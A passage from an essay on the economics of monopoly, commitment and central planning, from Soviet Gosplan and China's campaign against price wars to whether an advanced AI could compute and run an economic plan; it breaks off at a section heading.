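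A reputation is worth protecting only if the actor will need other people's trust again. Suppose the actor earns 10 a year from partners who trust it, and could gain 50 at once by cheating them all. Ignoring interest, it gains more by cheating if it expects to need them for less than five more years. An actor that no longer needed anyone else's labour, goods or consent would have little reason to protect its reputation.

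Governments also try to make their promises believable by handing decisions to an independent body. A government may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, for example, so many governments leave rates to a central bank that ministers can't overrule.

England's government could borrow much more after it accepted limits on its power. In 1672 Charles II suspended most payments on his debts, which ruined several bankers. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament had much firmer control over taxes and spending. *Constitutions and Commitment* (Douglass North and Barry Weingast, 1989) reports that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government wanted the money for a war with France, but lenders still had to believe that it would repay them.

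An actor above all courts could abolish an independent body as soon as it became inconvenient. The actor's promise would be believable only if the body had enough power to resist, for example by controlling the money or some of the troops. The leaders would then no longer be dominant on their own. A singleton could still bind its leaders this way, because its parts could check each other as courts check ministers in a republic.

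A monopolist that sells many goods may have less need to make promises about its later prices. *More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers a seller of many goods, each worth either a high or a low amount to the buyer. Suppose those amounts are 80 and 20, and equally likely. The seller can't tell what any one good is worth to the buyer, but 1,000 of them are very likely to be worth between 48,000 and 52,000 in total. It can offer them all together for slightly less than 48,000 and earn close to 50 per good without making such a promise.

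This fails if the seller can revise its offers often enough, and the seller then earns only about 20 per good. A dominant actor would probably deal with people over many things at once, which would help it. But if it could also change its terms every second, people would have more reason to wait for better ones.

### Would a monopoly slow innovation?

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because an innovation partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a monopolist makes a profit of 60 a year, and a new process would raise this to 100. The process is worth 40 a year to the monopolist, but 100 to a newcomer that could take over the whole market. If the research costs the equivalent of 60 a year, only the newcomer would pay for it.

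The argument assumes that the monopolist is safe from competition. If a newcomer could get the process and share the market, the monopolist might be left with 30 a year. It would then be 70 a year better off getting the process first, so it would pay for the research.

Standard Oil behaved in both ways. An independent firm, the Tidewater Pipe Company, built the first long-distance crude oil pipeline, and Standard quickly built its own after Tidewater showed that the idea worked. But Standard itself developed a way to refine kerosene from the sulphurous oil of Ohio and Indiana, which it had mostly been selling as cheap fuel.

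Arrow's effect could be useful if a race to innovate is harmful. In the example, the newcomer would spend 60 on research but raise the industry's profits by only 40, because the other 60 it earned would come from the old monopolist. The research would be a waste unless customers gained at least 20. If the research also endangered other people, they would be safer under a monopolist with no reason to pay for it.

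But the monopolist would hold back to protect its profits, so it would be just as slow to adopt an invention that made its products safer. This reluctance also weakens when the expected profits from a new technology are much larger than current profits. A company that earns 1 a year and expects to earn 1,000 from a new technology gains 999, almost as much as the 1,000 a newcomer would gain. A monopoly in AI might therefore do little to slow the development of far more powerful systems, though it would at least have no rival to beat.

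### The state above the monopoly

Every commercial monopoly has been subject to a state, even when it had an army. In the early 1800s the British East India Company ruled much of India and had more soldiers than the British army. Parliament still ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and took over its territories in 1858 after a large rebellion. A company that AI had made far stronger than any government might be harder to take over.

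States also help monopolies. Courts protected Standard Oil's pipelines and refineries from theft, and lenders and suppliers had more reason to trust the company's promises because they could sue if it broke a contract. No court could break up an actor above every state, but nobody could sue it either, so it would need another way to make people trust its promises.

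## What do planned economies show about command from the top?

The Soviet government had far more control over its economy than any commercial monopoly has had over a market. From the early 1930s until the late 1980s, it owned nearly all factories, banks and shops. It could forbid firms to compete and send their managers to prison, and no court could overrule it. If ownership and command were enough to direct an economy, Soviet leaders should have been able to direct theirs.

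### How the Soviet plan worked

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, chose priorities such as more steel or more tanks. The State Planning Commission, Gosplan, turned these into output targets for broad groups of products. Each industry's ministry divided its targets among its factories. The factories reported what they could make and what supplies they needed, and everyone then bargained over the figures.

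Gosplan drew up material balances to check that the targets fitted together. Each balance listed where a product would come from and who would use it, and the two sides had to match. If they didn't, planners could raise the target for that product, import more of it or give some users less.

Raising one target upsets other balances. Suppose each tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal to make, plus 0.1 tonnes of steel to replace worn-out mill machinery. Each tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel for rails and pit equipment. If the Politburo wants another 100 tonnes of steel for tractors, the mills need 10 tonnes of steel and 100 tonnes of coal to make it, and the mines need another 10 tonnes of steel to dig that coal. Those 20 tonnes of steel take 4 more to produce, the 4 take 0.8, and so on, so the mills must produce an extra 125 tonnes in total to supply 100 for tractors.

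| Extra tonnes | Output | Used by steel mills | Used by coal mines | Left for tractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 125 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Coal | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who ordered only 100 tonnes of steel would have 80 left for tractors, and correcting the order once, to 120 tonnes, would leave 96.

According to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), the Soviet economy had 12 million identifiable goods, but an annual plan included balances for fewer than 30,000. Even 30,000 goods make 900 million possible links between products. When shortages appeared, planners cut supplies to low-priority sectors, mostly those making consumer goods, instead of raising prices, as Linz explains in *Material Balances*.

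### How much did Stalin decide?

Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, survey what historians found in the Soviet archives after 1991. From about 1932 nobody challenged Stalin's power, and he could stop a nationwide terror with a single memorandum. But he had much less control over what happened after he gave an order, and his letters are full of complaints about orders that officials carried out only on paper.

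Stalin and the Politburo concentrated on the investment budget, the amount of grain the state collected and the supply of foreign currency. Ministries got their investment money in roubles and largely chose how to spend it, and nobody seems to have known how much construction it paid for.

Gosplan had less power than Western textbooks once attributed to it. Its fullest balances in the early 1930s covered thirty raw materials, eight sources of energy and four types of machinery, and it tried to avoid planning in more detail. Stalin valued it mainly as a source of honest reports, because it did not have to answer for the results.

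Plans also kept changing. Nearly every plan in the ministries' files is marked as a draft, and researchers have found only one final annual plan, for light industry in 1939. Any superior could revise a draft, which let Stalin move resources wherever he wanted. One supply official admitted to giving one branch 100 units and another 90, then reversing the amounts the next quarter to see what happened.

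Stalin could get almost any particular thing he insisted on, but he didn't have time to insist on everything. In 1934 he spent 1,700 hours in official meetings, or more than 200 eight-hour days. The Politburo made at least 2,300 recorded decisions a year in the 1930s, some of them about vegetable prices in Moscow. Subordinates referred even trivial questions to Stalin because he couldn't blame them for a decision they hadn't made.

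Stalin's ministers also competed with each other. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the party's fight against disloyal managers but began to defend them when he became minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich argued for the interests of the whole state until he took over transport and demanded more rails.

### Why factories misled the planners

Factories often met their targets without producing what planners wanted. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that they were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because their targets were set in tonnes. Targets in roubles had a similar flaw. A factory that owed the army 1,000 engines at 10 roubles each could meet its target by delivering 800 at 12.5 roubles. Gregory and Harrison describe aircraft managers who received a reprimand for poor work in 1934 and, days later, a reward for fulfilling the plan.

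Managers also hid how much they could produce, because planners usually set each target by adding a little to the previous year's output. Economists call this practice the ratchet. Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year, its first target is 100, and its manager gets a bonus for meeting the target. Each year the planners set the new target 3 per cent above what the factory made the year before. If the factory makes 120 at once, its next target is 123.6, and the manager loses the bonus. If it makes exactly what the plan requires, the target doesn't pass 120 until the eighth year, and the manager collects seven bonuses instead of one.

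The planners would have learned more if managers had believed a promise not to raise targets after a good year. But managers had no reason to believe such a promise, just as buyers don't believe a monopolist who promises never to cut its price.

The same habit kept supplies going to whoever had got them first. The government met 15 per cent of orders for motor vehicles in 1932 and almost 90 per cent by early 1937, partly because output had grown and partly because customers had learned to ask for little more than they got the year before. This avoided a lot of argument, but it preserved an original distribution that was close to random.

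A third problem was that factories could count on the state to rescue them. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this the soft budget constraint. Suppose a dam will cost 120 and be worth 100, but its builders claim that it will cost 60. After spending the 60, the state learns that finishing the dam will cost another 60. It now makes sense to pay, because the finished dam will be worth 100. Builders who expect this have no reason to give an honest estimate. The state could still punish the managers, but it did not close their factories.

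A factory that can't go bankrupt orders as many supplies as it can, which makes shortages worse. In 1932 Ordzhonikidze tried to fix this by cancelling the central supply plans for equipment in several industries and letting factories make their own contracts. Buyers placed hugely inflated orders, and suppliers had no instructions about whom to refuse. In the spring of 1933 the Politburo had the most radical reformers dismissed.

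Harsher punishment did not solve these problems. From June 1940, arriving more than twenty minutes late for work was a crime. Courts and tribunals passed 35.8 million sentences for all offences between 1940 and mid-1955, enough to cover about a third of the adult population if nobody was sentenced twice. Yet in eight ministries in 1947, only about 16 per cent of workers who left their jobs without permission were convicted. Managers and workers covered for each other, while a bus breakdown could make all the passengers late enough to break the law. As in the earlier example of mistaken punishments, a penalty deters people only if obeying the rule makes them much less likely to be punished.

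### The second economy

In a 1977 article, the economist Gregory Grossman described what he named the "second economy", which was production and trade that people carried on for private gain or in knowing breach of the law. Families' private plots were legal, and they produced about a quarter of Soviet farm output by value on a few per cent of the farmland. Other parts were illegal, such as the workshops that ran secretly inside state factories on diverted materials.

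Grossman and Vladimir Treml later surveyed about a thousand families who had emigrated to the United States. Grossman estimated from their answers that urban households had earned roughly 30 per cent of their income privately in the late 1970s. Emigrants were not typical, and Byung-Yeon Kim later estimated about half that share from official household surveys. But people had good reason to hide illegal income from official surveyors, so the true share may lie between the two.

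The official economy depended on some of this trade. When planning mistakes left factories without parts, managers bartered for them, in one case with a suitcase full of cigarettes. Ministers expected a good manager to find supplies by any means. Gregory and Harrison conclude that most of the illegal dealing in the Stalin-era records served to fulfil the plan, not to enrich managers. Ending all of it would have halted many factories, but tolerating it let managers build networks that Moscow didn't control.

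### What command did well

Few governments have shifted resources as quickly as the Soviet Union's did. Output doubled between 1928 and 1937, and investment quadrupled. In the second half of 1941, the government moved more than 1,500 large factories east, out of reach of the German army, and in 1942 the country built far more tanks than Germany. It tested an atomic bomb in 1949, launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961. Economists still disagree about how much of the early growth a market economy could have matched.

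Central command worked better for military projects than for consumer goods. Leaders could follow military projects closely because there were few of them, and could fairly easily see whether a tank ran or a rocket flew. The army could also complain to the Politburo about bad equipment, while shoppers mostly had to accept what they found. Gregory and Harrison add that Soviet leaders decided which technologies to fund mainly by watching progress abroad. A dominant actor far ahead of everyone else could not use others' progress as a guide in this way.

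Stalin could control how much land the collective farms sowed and how much grain the state took, but not the size of the harvest. Yields collapsed, and the state took more grain anyway. Between 5.5 and 6.5 million people died in the famine of 1932–33.

Even Stalin had to consider how his subjects would react. He wanted as much investment as possible, but hungry workers produced less and might revolt. Gregory and Harrison think this is why the Politburo cut investment in 1933 and again in 1937.

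### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, in Soviet Central Asia, was the world's fourth-largest lake. The government diverted more and more water from the two rivers that fed it, mainly to grow cotton in the desert. By 1991 the lake had lost about half its area. Commercial fishing had ended, and winds carried salt and farm chemicals from the dry lake bed into nearby towns.

An owner of both an oil pool and the farms downstream would have a reason not to pollute the farms. The Soviet state likewise owned both the cotton fields and the fishing fleets, but its irrigation officials had little incentive to protect the lake. They had targets for irrigated land and cotton, and lost fish did not count against them. Farms paid nothing for water, so they had little reason to save it, and a good deal soaked away through unlined canals.

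Even with better information, the Politburo might have made the same choice. Soviet specialists had expected the Aral Sea to shrink, and some thought the cotton was worth more than the fish. Suppose the extra cotton was worth 10 to the state, the lost fish 3, and the harm to local people's health 12. A state that ignored the harm to health would count a gain of 7 from the canals, although the country as a whole would lose 5. This externality arose without private profit. People near the lake bore most of the harm and had no vote or free press to make the leaders take it into account.

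### Promotion contests in China

China now has large private companies and prices mostly set by markets, but the Communist Party still appoints local leaders. According to one influential theory, the Party has used this power to run a promotion contest, in which the officials whose areas grow fastest rise to higher posts.

This can create internal competition that the centre doesn't want. Suppose ten mayors are competing for one promotion. A mayor who subsidises a solar factory gets ahead if no one else does, but if all ten do, each still has a one in ten chance and the country has ten solar factories when it may have needed two.

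The evidence on whether Chinese officials are promoted for economic growth is mixed. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) studied provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) studied who rose in the party's Central Committee and found that ties to top leaders helped, but found no sign that growth did. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) found that economic performance mattered more for lower posts than for higher ones, which may partly explain the difference. Growth and promotion may also be linked because the party sends its favourites to places that are about to grow anyway.

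Local leaders also want factories for the jobs and tax revenue they bring. RAND's *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China* (2025) traces the country's surplus factories to a system in which the centre tightly controls appointments and strategy while local officials chase investment. Trivium China's *Qiushi article on involution and overcapacity hints at policy response* (2025) reports that the party's own journal, *Qiushi*, made a similar diagnosis that July. The journal blamed performance measures that reward short-term growth. It also blamed local officials for keeping failing firms alive, which is a version of Kornai's soft budget constraint.

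### The campaign against involution

"Involution", or *neijuan*, is the Chinese term for competition that intensifies without leaving the competitors better off. Chinese leaders have made curbing it a priority since mid-2024, especially in solar power, electric cars and online shopping, according to Caixin Global's *How Tackle 'Race to the Bottom' Competition* (2025). Producer prices had been falling for 33 months when that article appeared in July 2025. The Carnegie Endowment reported that a Politburo meeting later that month made price wars and surplus capacity one of its main concerns.

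Between 2015 and 2017, the government cut surplus capacity mainly in state-owned firms. *China's fight against price wars is an uphill battle* (The Star, 2025) points out that most of the new targets are private. Many firms have made only voluntary pledges, and indebted local governments may keep subsidising them.

China's central government has relied largely on rules against selling below cost, which are hard to apply without knowing each firm's costs. In September 2026 it issued accounting rules for determining those costs. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) says regulators should use a firm's own cost where they can calculate it, and otherwise the industry average with some allowance below it. An official quoted in the article said the campaign was showing results but irrational competition was still prominent in some industries.

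China's producer prices were 5.7 per cent higher in October than a year earlier, the National Bureau of Statistics reported in *2026年10月份工业生产者出厂价格同比上涨5.7% 环比上涨0.7%* (2026). Mining prices rose 27.9 per cent, but factory prices for consumer goods fell 0.1 per cent. Six industries, mostly in energy, accounted for more than 80 per cent of October's increase, according to Xinhua's *China's PPI continues monthly rise on higher energy prices* (2026). The campaign probably did little to raise oil and coal prices. But Xinhua credits capacity adjustments with helping some industries, and car prices held steady in October after falling for three months.

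The capacity figures are less encouraging. The Bureau's *2026年三季度全国规模以上工业产能利用率为73.1%* (2026) shows that industry used 73.1 per cent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, down from 74.6 per cent a year earlier. Carmakers used only 66.2 per cent. Caixin's *三季度工业产能利用率微升至73.1% 汽车制造业创10个季度以来最低* (2026) adds that this was their lowest rate in ten quarters and that steel was still declining, while industries related to solar power and batteries had begun to recover.

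China's industrial profits rose 15.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, but electronics, which benefited from demand for AI, contributed 9.6 percentage points of that rise, according to Global Times' *China's industrial profits rise 15.5% in first nine months of 2026* (2026). Carmakers did much worse, with a profit margin of 1.4 per cent in September, the lowest for any month on record, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry*.

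Carmakers also found ways around the rules. In February 2026 the market regulator issued a guide against below-cost sales and misleading offers, but ordinary promotions remained legal. The commentator 洗车日 (2026), in *监管都出手喊反内卷了，为啥汽车价格战还在升级？*, says carmakers then kept their list prices steady and offered cheaper loans and trade-in subsidies instead, so they could obey the letter of the rule. However, Shu (2026), in *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition*, reports that the price war is cooling and that regulators are pushing carmakers to compete on technology and service.

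### A price war in solar power

The campaign had its clearest success, and then a reversal, in polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels. According to 中财网's *光伏上游"自杀式"价格战迎终局？* (2026), a Chinese press report, the price rose from 34,400 yuan a tonne in July 2025 to 53,200 that September, as producers expected the government to restrain competition. Panel makers were unhappy about having to pay more.

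In January 2026 the market regulator warned the producers about their joint company for buying up surplus capacity, objecting that it was really a way to control output and divide the market. By July the price had dropped to 31,000 yuan, well below the 40,000 or more that most producers needed to cover their costs. The government wanted producers to stop undercutting each other without forming a cartel, but an agreement to stop the undercutting could also create a cartel.

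Eight producers with over 80 per cent of the industry's capacity tried again in August, promising not to sell below cost as defined by a new industry standard (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). A company that also makes panels could still take its losses on the panels. The same eight firms met again in October to discuss below-cost sales and output cuts (*Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply*, 2026).

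In November the chairman of Tongwei, one of the eight, said that the campaign had not achieved notable results and that the solar industry was using only about half its capacity. Li (2026), in *刘汉元：多晶硅行业最有条件"反内卷"成功*, quotes him as saying he was still hopeful about polysilicon because fewer than twenty companies in the world make it. Demand had also fallen sharply, with China installing 53.9 per cent less new solar capacity in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier.

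This makes it hard to judge the campaign, since prices and capacity use might have fallen further without it. It also suggests that price wars are partly a symptom of weak demand. Sorensen argues in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* that Chinese households buy too little of what the country makes. If so, a ban on price cuts would mostly leave companies with more unsold goods.

### Knowledge, incentives or aims?

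If Gosplan had known every factory's needs and capacity, it could have completed its balances, and managers would have gained nothing by hiding what they could produce. The ratchet problem therefore came from both bad incentives and missing knowledge. Economists including Ludwig von Mises, Oskar Lange and Hayek disputed whether planners could ever have had such knowledge.

Better knowledge would have helped less with soft budgets, where the state covers a company's losses. The Soviet state often knew which factories were losing money and kept funding them anyway. Beijing knows that solar companies are selling below cost, but each company still gains by winning an order, and each mayor gains by keeping a factory open.

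If every Soviet official had been perfectly loyal, Gosplan would have received honest reports, but about far more goods than it could handle. The Aral Sea would still have shrunk, because the leaders wanted cotton. Shops would still have been short of goods, because Stalin put investment first. Some of these aims came from outside pressure. The Soviet Union was in an arms race, and a ruler with no foreign rivals could have spent less on tanks.

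China's leaders chose the criteria for judging local officials and could change them. But they also set an annual growth target and want the country to lead in solar power and electric cars. Competition between local governments has helped with both, so ending it might mean accepting slower growth.

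## Could an advanced AI know enough to run an economy?

Gosplan drew up balances for only a small fraction of Soviet goods. An advanced AI could do far more arithmetic than Gosplan's staff. But economists have disagreed since 1920 about whether arithmetic is what makes planning hard.

### Prices, trial and error, and scattered facts

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not compare different ways of making things. Suppose a dam takes either 100 tonnes of steel and 500 days of labour, or 40 tonnes and 900 days. If a tonne of steel is worth five days of labour, the first method uses less overall, the equivalent of 1,000 days of labour against 1,100. If a tonne is worth ten days, the second method uses less, at 1,300 days against 1,500.

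In a market, builders can look up the price of steel, which reflects what other users would pay for it. A state that owned every mine, mill and machine would never sell them. Mises concluded that these goods would have no real prices, so planners couldn't tell which of two possible dams was more wasteful.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for each good, and managers would treat it as fixed. If factories offered 80 tonnes of steel at a price of 60 and users wanted 100, the board would raise the price. If supply and demand were both 90 tonnes at a price of 70, it would keep that price. In an essay published in 1967, Lange added that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second.

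Friedrich Hayek thought this missed the hardest part, which is gathering the facts that go into the equations. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he wrote that these facts are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". A shipper knows which boats will sail half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break down. Prices let other people benefit from such knowledge without having it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere use less of it, although few know why.

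Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can act on it but can't fully put it into words. Other facts don't exist until someone tries something new, and Hayek later described competition as a procedure for discovering them. So an AI planner would have to compute a plan, gather the facts people already have, and discover what nobody knows yet. More intelligence would probably help with all three tasks, but not equally.

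### Computing the plan

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) estimates how long it would take to compute a plan for an economy. It treats the plan as a linear programme, in which the planner chooses quantities of many goods to maximise a weighted total without exceeding the available resources. With the best guaranteed method at the time, the number of steps grew roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of quantities, so a problem a thousand times larger took about 30 billion times as long (1,000^3.5).

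Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million quantities, one for each Soviet product, in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to list each good separately for each place. With a thousand places, the plan would have 12 billion quantities, and the computer would need 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

Settling for a rougher answer saves little time, since allowing an error of 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent would only halve the number of steps. Computing only the prices, as Lange proposed, does not help either, because as far as anyone knew, that was just as hard as computing the whole plan.

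Dividing the economy into a thousand separate problems would make planning much faster. A thousand computers could solve them all in a second, but only by ignoring the connections between them, such as the fact that two factories can't employ the same worker. Shalizi observes that each computer would then be much like a firm, with mismatches between their plans like those in a market.

Computers and methods have improved a lot since 2012. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, report solving a linear programme with 13.6 billion quantities in about 32 minutes on 76 graphics processors. This programme is slightly larger than the plan that would have taken Shalizi's computer a thousand years. Their program starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly, using simple multiplications that many processors can share.

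However, this problem was artificial and had a very convenient structure. It had only about two million constraints, and each quantity appeared in three of them on average. A plan that balanced supply and demand for every good in every place would have about 12 billion constraints, and making a car takes far more than three inputs.

The number of quantities is also a poor guide to difficulty. Deza and colleagues solved another problem with only 32 million quantities, but it took eight hours on eight processors, about 1.6 times as much processor time as the problem 430 times its size. They did not solve a harder version with the same number of quantities. So Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years is no longer a good one, but nobody has shown that computing a real national plan would take half an hour.

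The theory has advanced too. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November. Its guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of quantities and constraints, whereas older limits also rose with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of steps could still rise steeply with the number of goods, so the algorithm alone doesn't make a national plan practical. But AI found the algorithm, which suggests that an advanced AI could improve planning methods as well as run them.

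Real economies aren't linear, either. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much with ten passengers as with a hundred, and half a flight is useless. Fixed costs like this are common, and no known method solves all such problems efficiently. Shalizi points out that fixed costs also undermine the standard proofs that markets are efficient. A planner can therefore match a market without finding the best possible plan, since the market won't find it either.

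### Is there a limit in principle?

A stronger objection would be that no computer, however fast, could solve the planning problem. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) take a step toward this argument in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, which restates Mises's theory of human action as axioms in formal logic. They derive several of his conclusions, such as the law that each extra unit of a good serves a less urgent purpose, and a computer has checked that the axioms are consistent.

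They also outline a result that they leave to later work. They state that it is undecidable whether an economy has a feasible allocation that meets a planner's target, meaning that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every economy their extended theory allows. Some of these economies can imitate any computer program, so an algorithm that always answered the planner's question could also tell whether any given program would ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

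Komendarczyk and colleagues limit their claim to algorithms on physical machines. They say it does not rule out an omniscient planner who could see everyone's valuations and the future. An advanced AI would not be omniscient, so this exception doesn't cover it.

Still, the result would be a weak obstacle even for an ordinary computer. Programmers often prove that a particular program will finish, although no method works for all programs. Similarly, a planner has to handle only one economy and can choose targets it knows how to meet. If a computer can compute anything that people and firms can, a market couldn't answer the question for every economy either.

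### What should the plan maximise?

A planner with faster computers would still need a way to decide how many towels a coat is worth. A company can compare the two by what each would earn. But the planner of a whole economy sets the prices itself, so it can't use income to compare them without first deciding what the prices should be.

Shalizi doubts that any person or committee could have real preferences about billions of items. Citizens could vote on a summary, but officials would then fill in the details, which also involve value judgements. A dictator would face the same problem, because no one has preferences about every size of ball bearing.

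An AI could do better here by predicting what each person would choose. But it would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences. Markets give more weight to people with more money, which Shalizi considers a bad way to decide. A dominant actor could impose its own decision. That would make planning easier, since a ruler who wants only tanks and bread has fewer trade-offs to consider, but it would not give people what they want.

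### Gathering the facts

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI is weakening Hayek's objection. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters now has detailed sales data from every store. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies was already using a program at its headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, which biscuits to promote and when to give away free samples.

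AI can also pick up skills that people can't describe, by finding patterns in transcripts or eye movements of good workers. Once a computer holds this knowledge, a company can copy it to headquarters at almost no cost.

American retailing has become more centralised, as one would expect from this argument. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. But Walmart still buys from outside suppliers and competes with other shops, so it can use market prices to judge its decisions. Its success doesn't show that a planner could manage without those prices.

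Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more sceptical of AI in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that human intelligence is largely situational and social, so people can adapt to an unusual setting or work out what someone else intends. A program that has learned from past data may do badly when people change their behaviour. AI has improved a good deal since then, but a central planner would change people's behaviour more than almost anyone else would, making past data less useful.

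People may also lie, as Soviet factory managers did about their capacity, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical way to deal with this. Cameras and electricity meters could show how much a factory produces, but it's harder to observe how much more it could produce if its workers wanted to.

### When does central ownership pay?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model to find out when it is efficient to centralise decisions. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the people who run its two cafés. The three parties first decide who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and afterwards they bargain over the proceeds.

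A manager who owns her café can keep running it if the bargaining fails, so she has more reason to make an effort. A headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them, for example by moving stock between them, which may make everyone's effort more valuable. The model uses two numbers to compare these advantages:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. If λ is 2, a manager's effort is worth twice as much when headquarters runs both cafés together as when it works with hers alone.
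- α (alpha) is local autonomy. If α is 0.2, a manager working alone gets a fifth of the value that the same effort would have produced with headquarters' help.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party what it would add on average if the three arrived in random order. A manager arrives before headquarters half the time, and then adds only what she can produce alone. She arrives after headquarters but before the other manager one time in six. She arrives last one time in three, and what she adds then is the same no matter who owns the cafés.

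If we leave out that last case, her reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 when headquarters owns the cafés, because she owns nothing to fall back on. When she owns her café, her reward is proportional to 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6, so coordination must make her effort over 60 per cent more valuable.

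This assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' local knowledge. If it can't, a café is useless to headquarters without its manager, and the model always favours local ownership. Hayek reached the same conclusion, which AI challenges by making the knowledge transferable.

Headquarters also has to process what it learns. If there are *N* cafés and it can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

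λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, central ownership is worthwhile only if λ exceeds about 12 when headquarters can handle ten cafés (*K* = 10), but the threshold falls to about 1.2 when it can handle all 100. An AI that increased *K* from 10 to 100 could therefore make central ownership worthwhile without any change in the business.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With two cafés and α at 0.2, central ownership could still be better when λ is 1.5, because headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés. The formula for *N* cafés assumes that the managers are identical and that coordination is worth the same whichever cafés it involves. It also compares only two extremes, although a headquarters that could handle ten cafés might buy those ten and leave the other ninety alone.

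The model concerns which arrangement produces more, but a dominant actor might not care about output. It could take over every café even if this wasted half their value, and if it had no rivals, the waste would not let anyone outgrow it.

### What could keep decisions local?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to centralise decisions overall, but they describe several forces that favour decentralisation. People may keep an advantage in rare cases, where there is little data, and in work that depends on touch or on reading a face, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves. Even in an economy run entirely by machines, local machines might make their own decisions when signals take too long to reach the centre.

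The law could keep decisions local too. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can prevent a company from pooling data, and many people want human judges to decide criminal sentences. A dominant actor could repeal such laws, so they would restrain a large company more than a world government.

AI could also make the economy harder to predict. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a "red queen" scenario, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run just to stay in the same place. In this scenario, AI helps the planner predict more of what might happen, but everyone else's use of AI increases the number of possibilities the planner has to consider.

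The formula shows how the planner could fall behind even as AI makes it more capable. Suppose the planner can handle 50 of 100 businesses and α is 0.2, so λ must exceed about 2.4. AI then lets the planner handle 500 businesses, but also helps people start new ones, bringing the total to 2,000. The threshold for λ doubles to about 4.8.

A dominant actor would have an advantage in this contest because its AI would be much better than its subjects' AI. It could also restrict which AI they used. This would make them easier to predict, but the actor would lose much of what their AI could have produced.

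### A simulation in which the planner won

An experiment from June 2026 seems to favour planning. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planning program with two simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors. The program estimated what consumers wanted, then calculated each sector's output as in the steel and coal example.

The score combined eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution. In five economies held out from the main set of ten, the planner's average loss was 0.110, compared with 0.313 for an ordinary market and 0.270 for a market with more trading between sectors and more insurance against shocks. The planner also did best in another hundred economies.

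Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better, because several of his design choices favour the planner. Each economy had only 140 firms, which the program assigned at random to 150 sectors. In a typical economy, 61 sectors had no firm and no firm could move into them, but the planner could order production in every sector.

Unlike the markets, the planner also had a rule to supply at least 94 per cent of the demand for essential goods where capacity allowed, and unmet demand for essentials was part of the score. The simulation fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so the planner could not lose points for them.

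The most important choice for Hayek's argument was to give the planner the full table of which sectors supplied which, every sector's capacity, and summaries of local information. The planner's estimates of demand were also off by only about 3 per cent on average. Hayek argued that no planner could get facts like these, so this setup doesn't test his objection.

One choice helped the markets by letting their firms produce goods without buying inputs. Fernández Salguero thinks the choices together still strongly favour the planner. He suggests a fairer test, in which both systems face the same physical limits and firms can enter new sectors.

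The same study also tested whether people gained by lying about their needs. Those who reported greater need received more, but anyone whose report differed from an audit's estimate lost points. Exaggerating left people worse off on average, and the audit flagged 91 per cent of false reports. This worked because the audit already had a fairly good estimate of what each person needed, and a planner with such estimates would have much less need to ask.

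### Discovering what nobody knows

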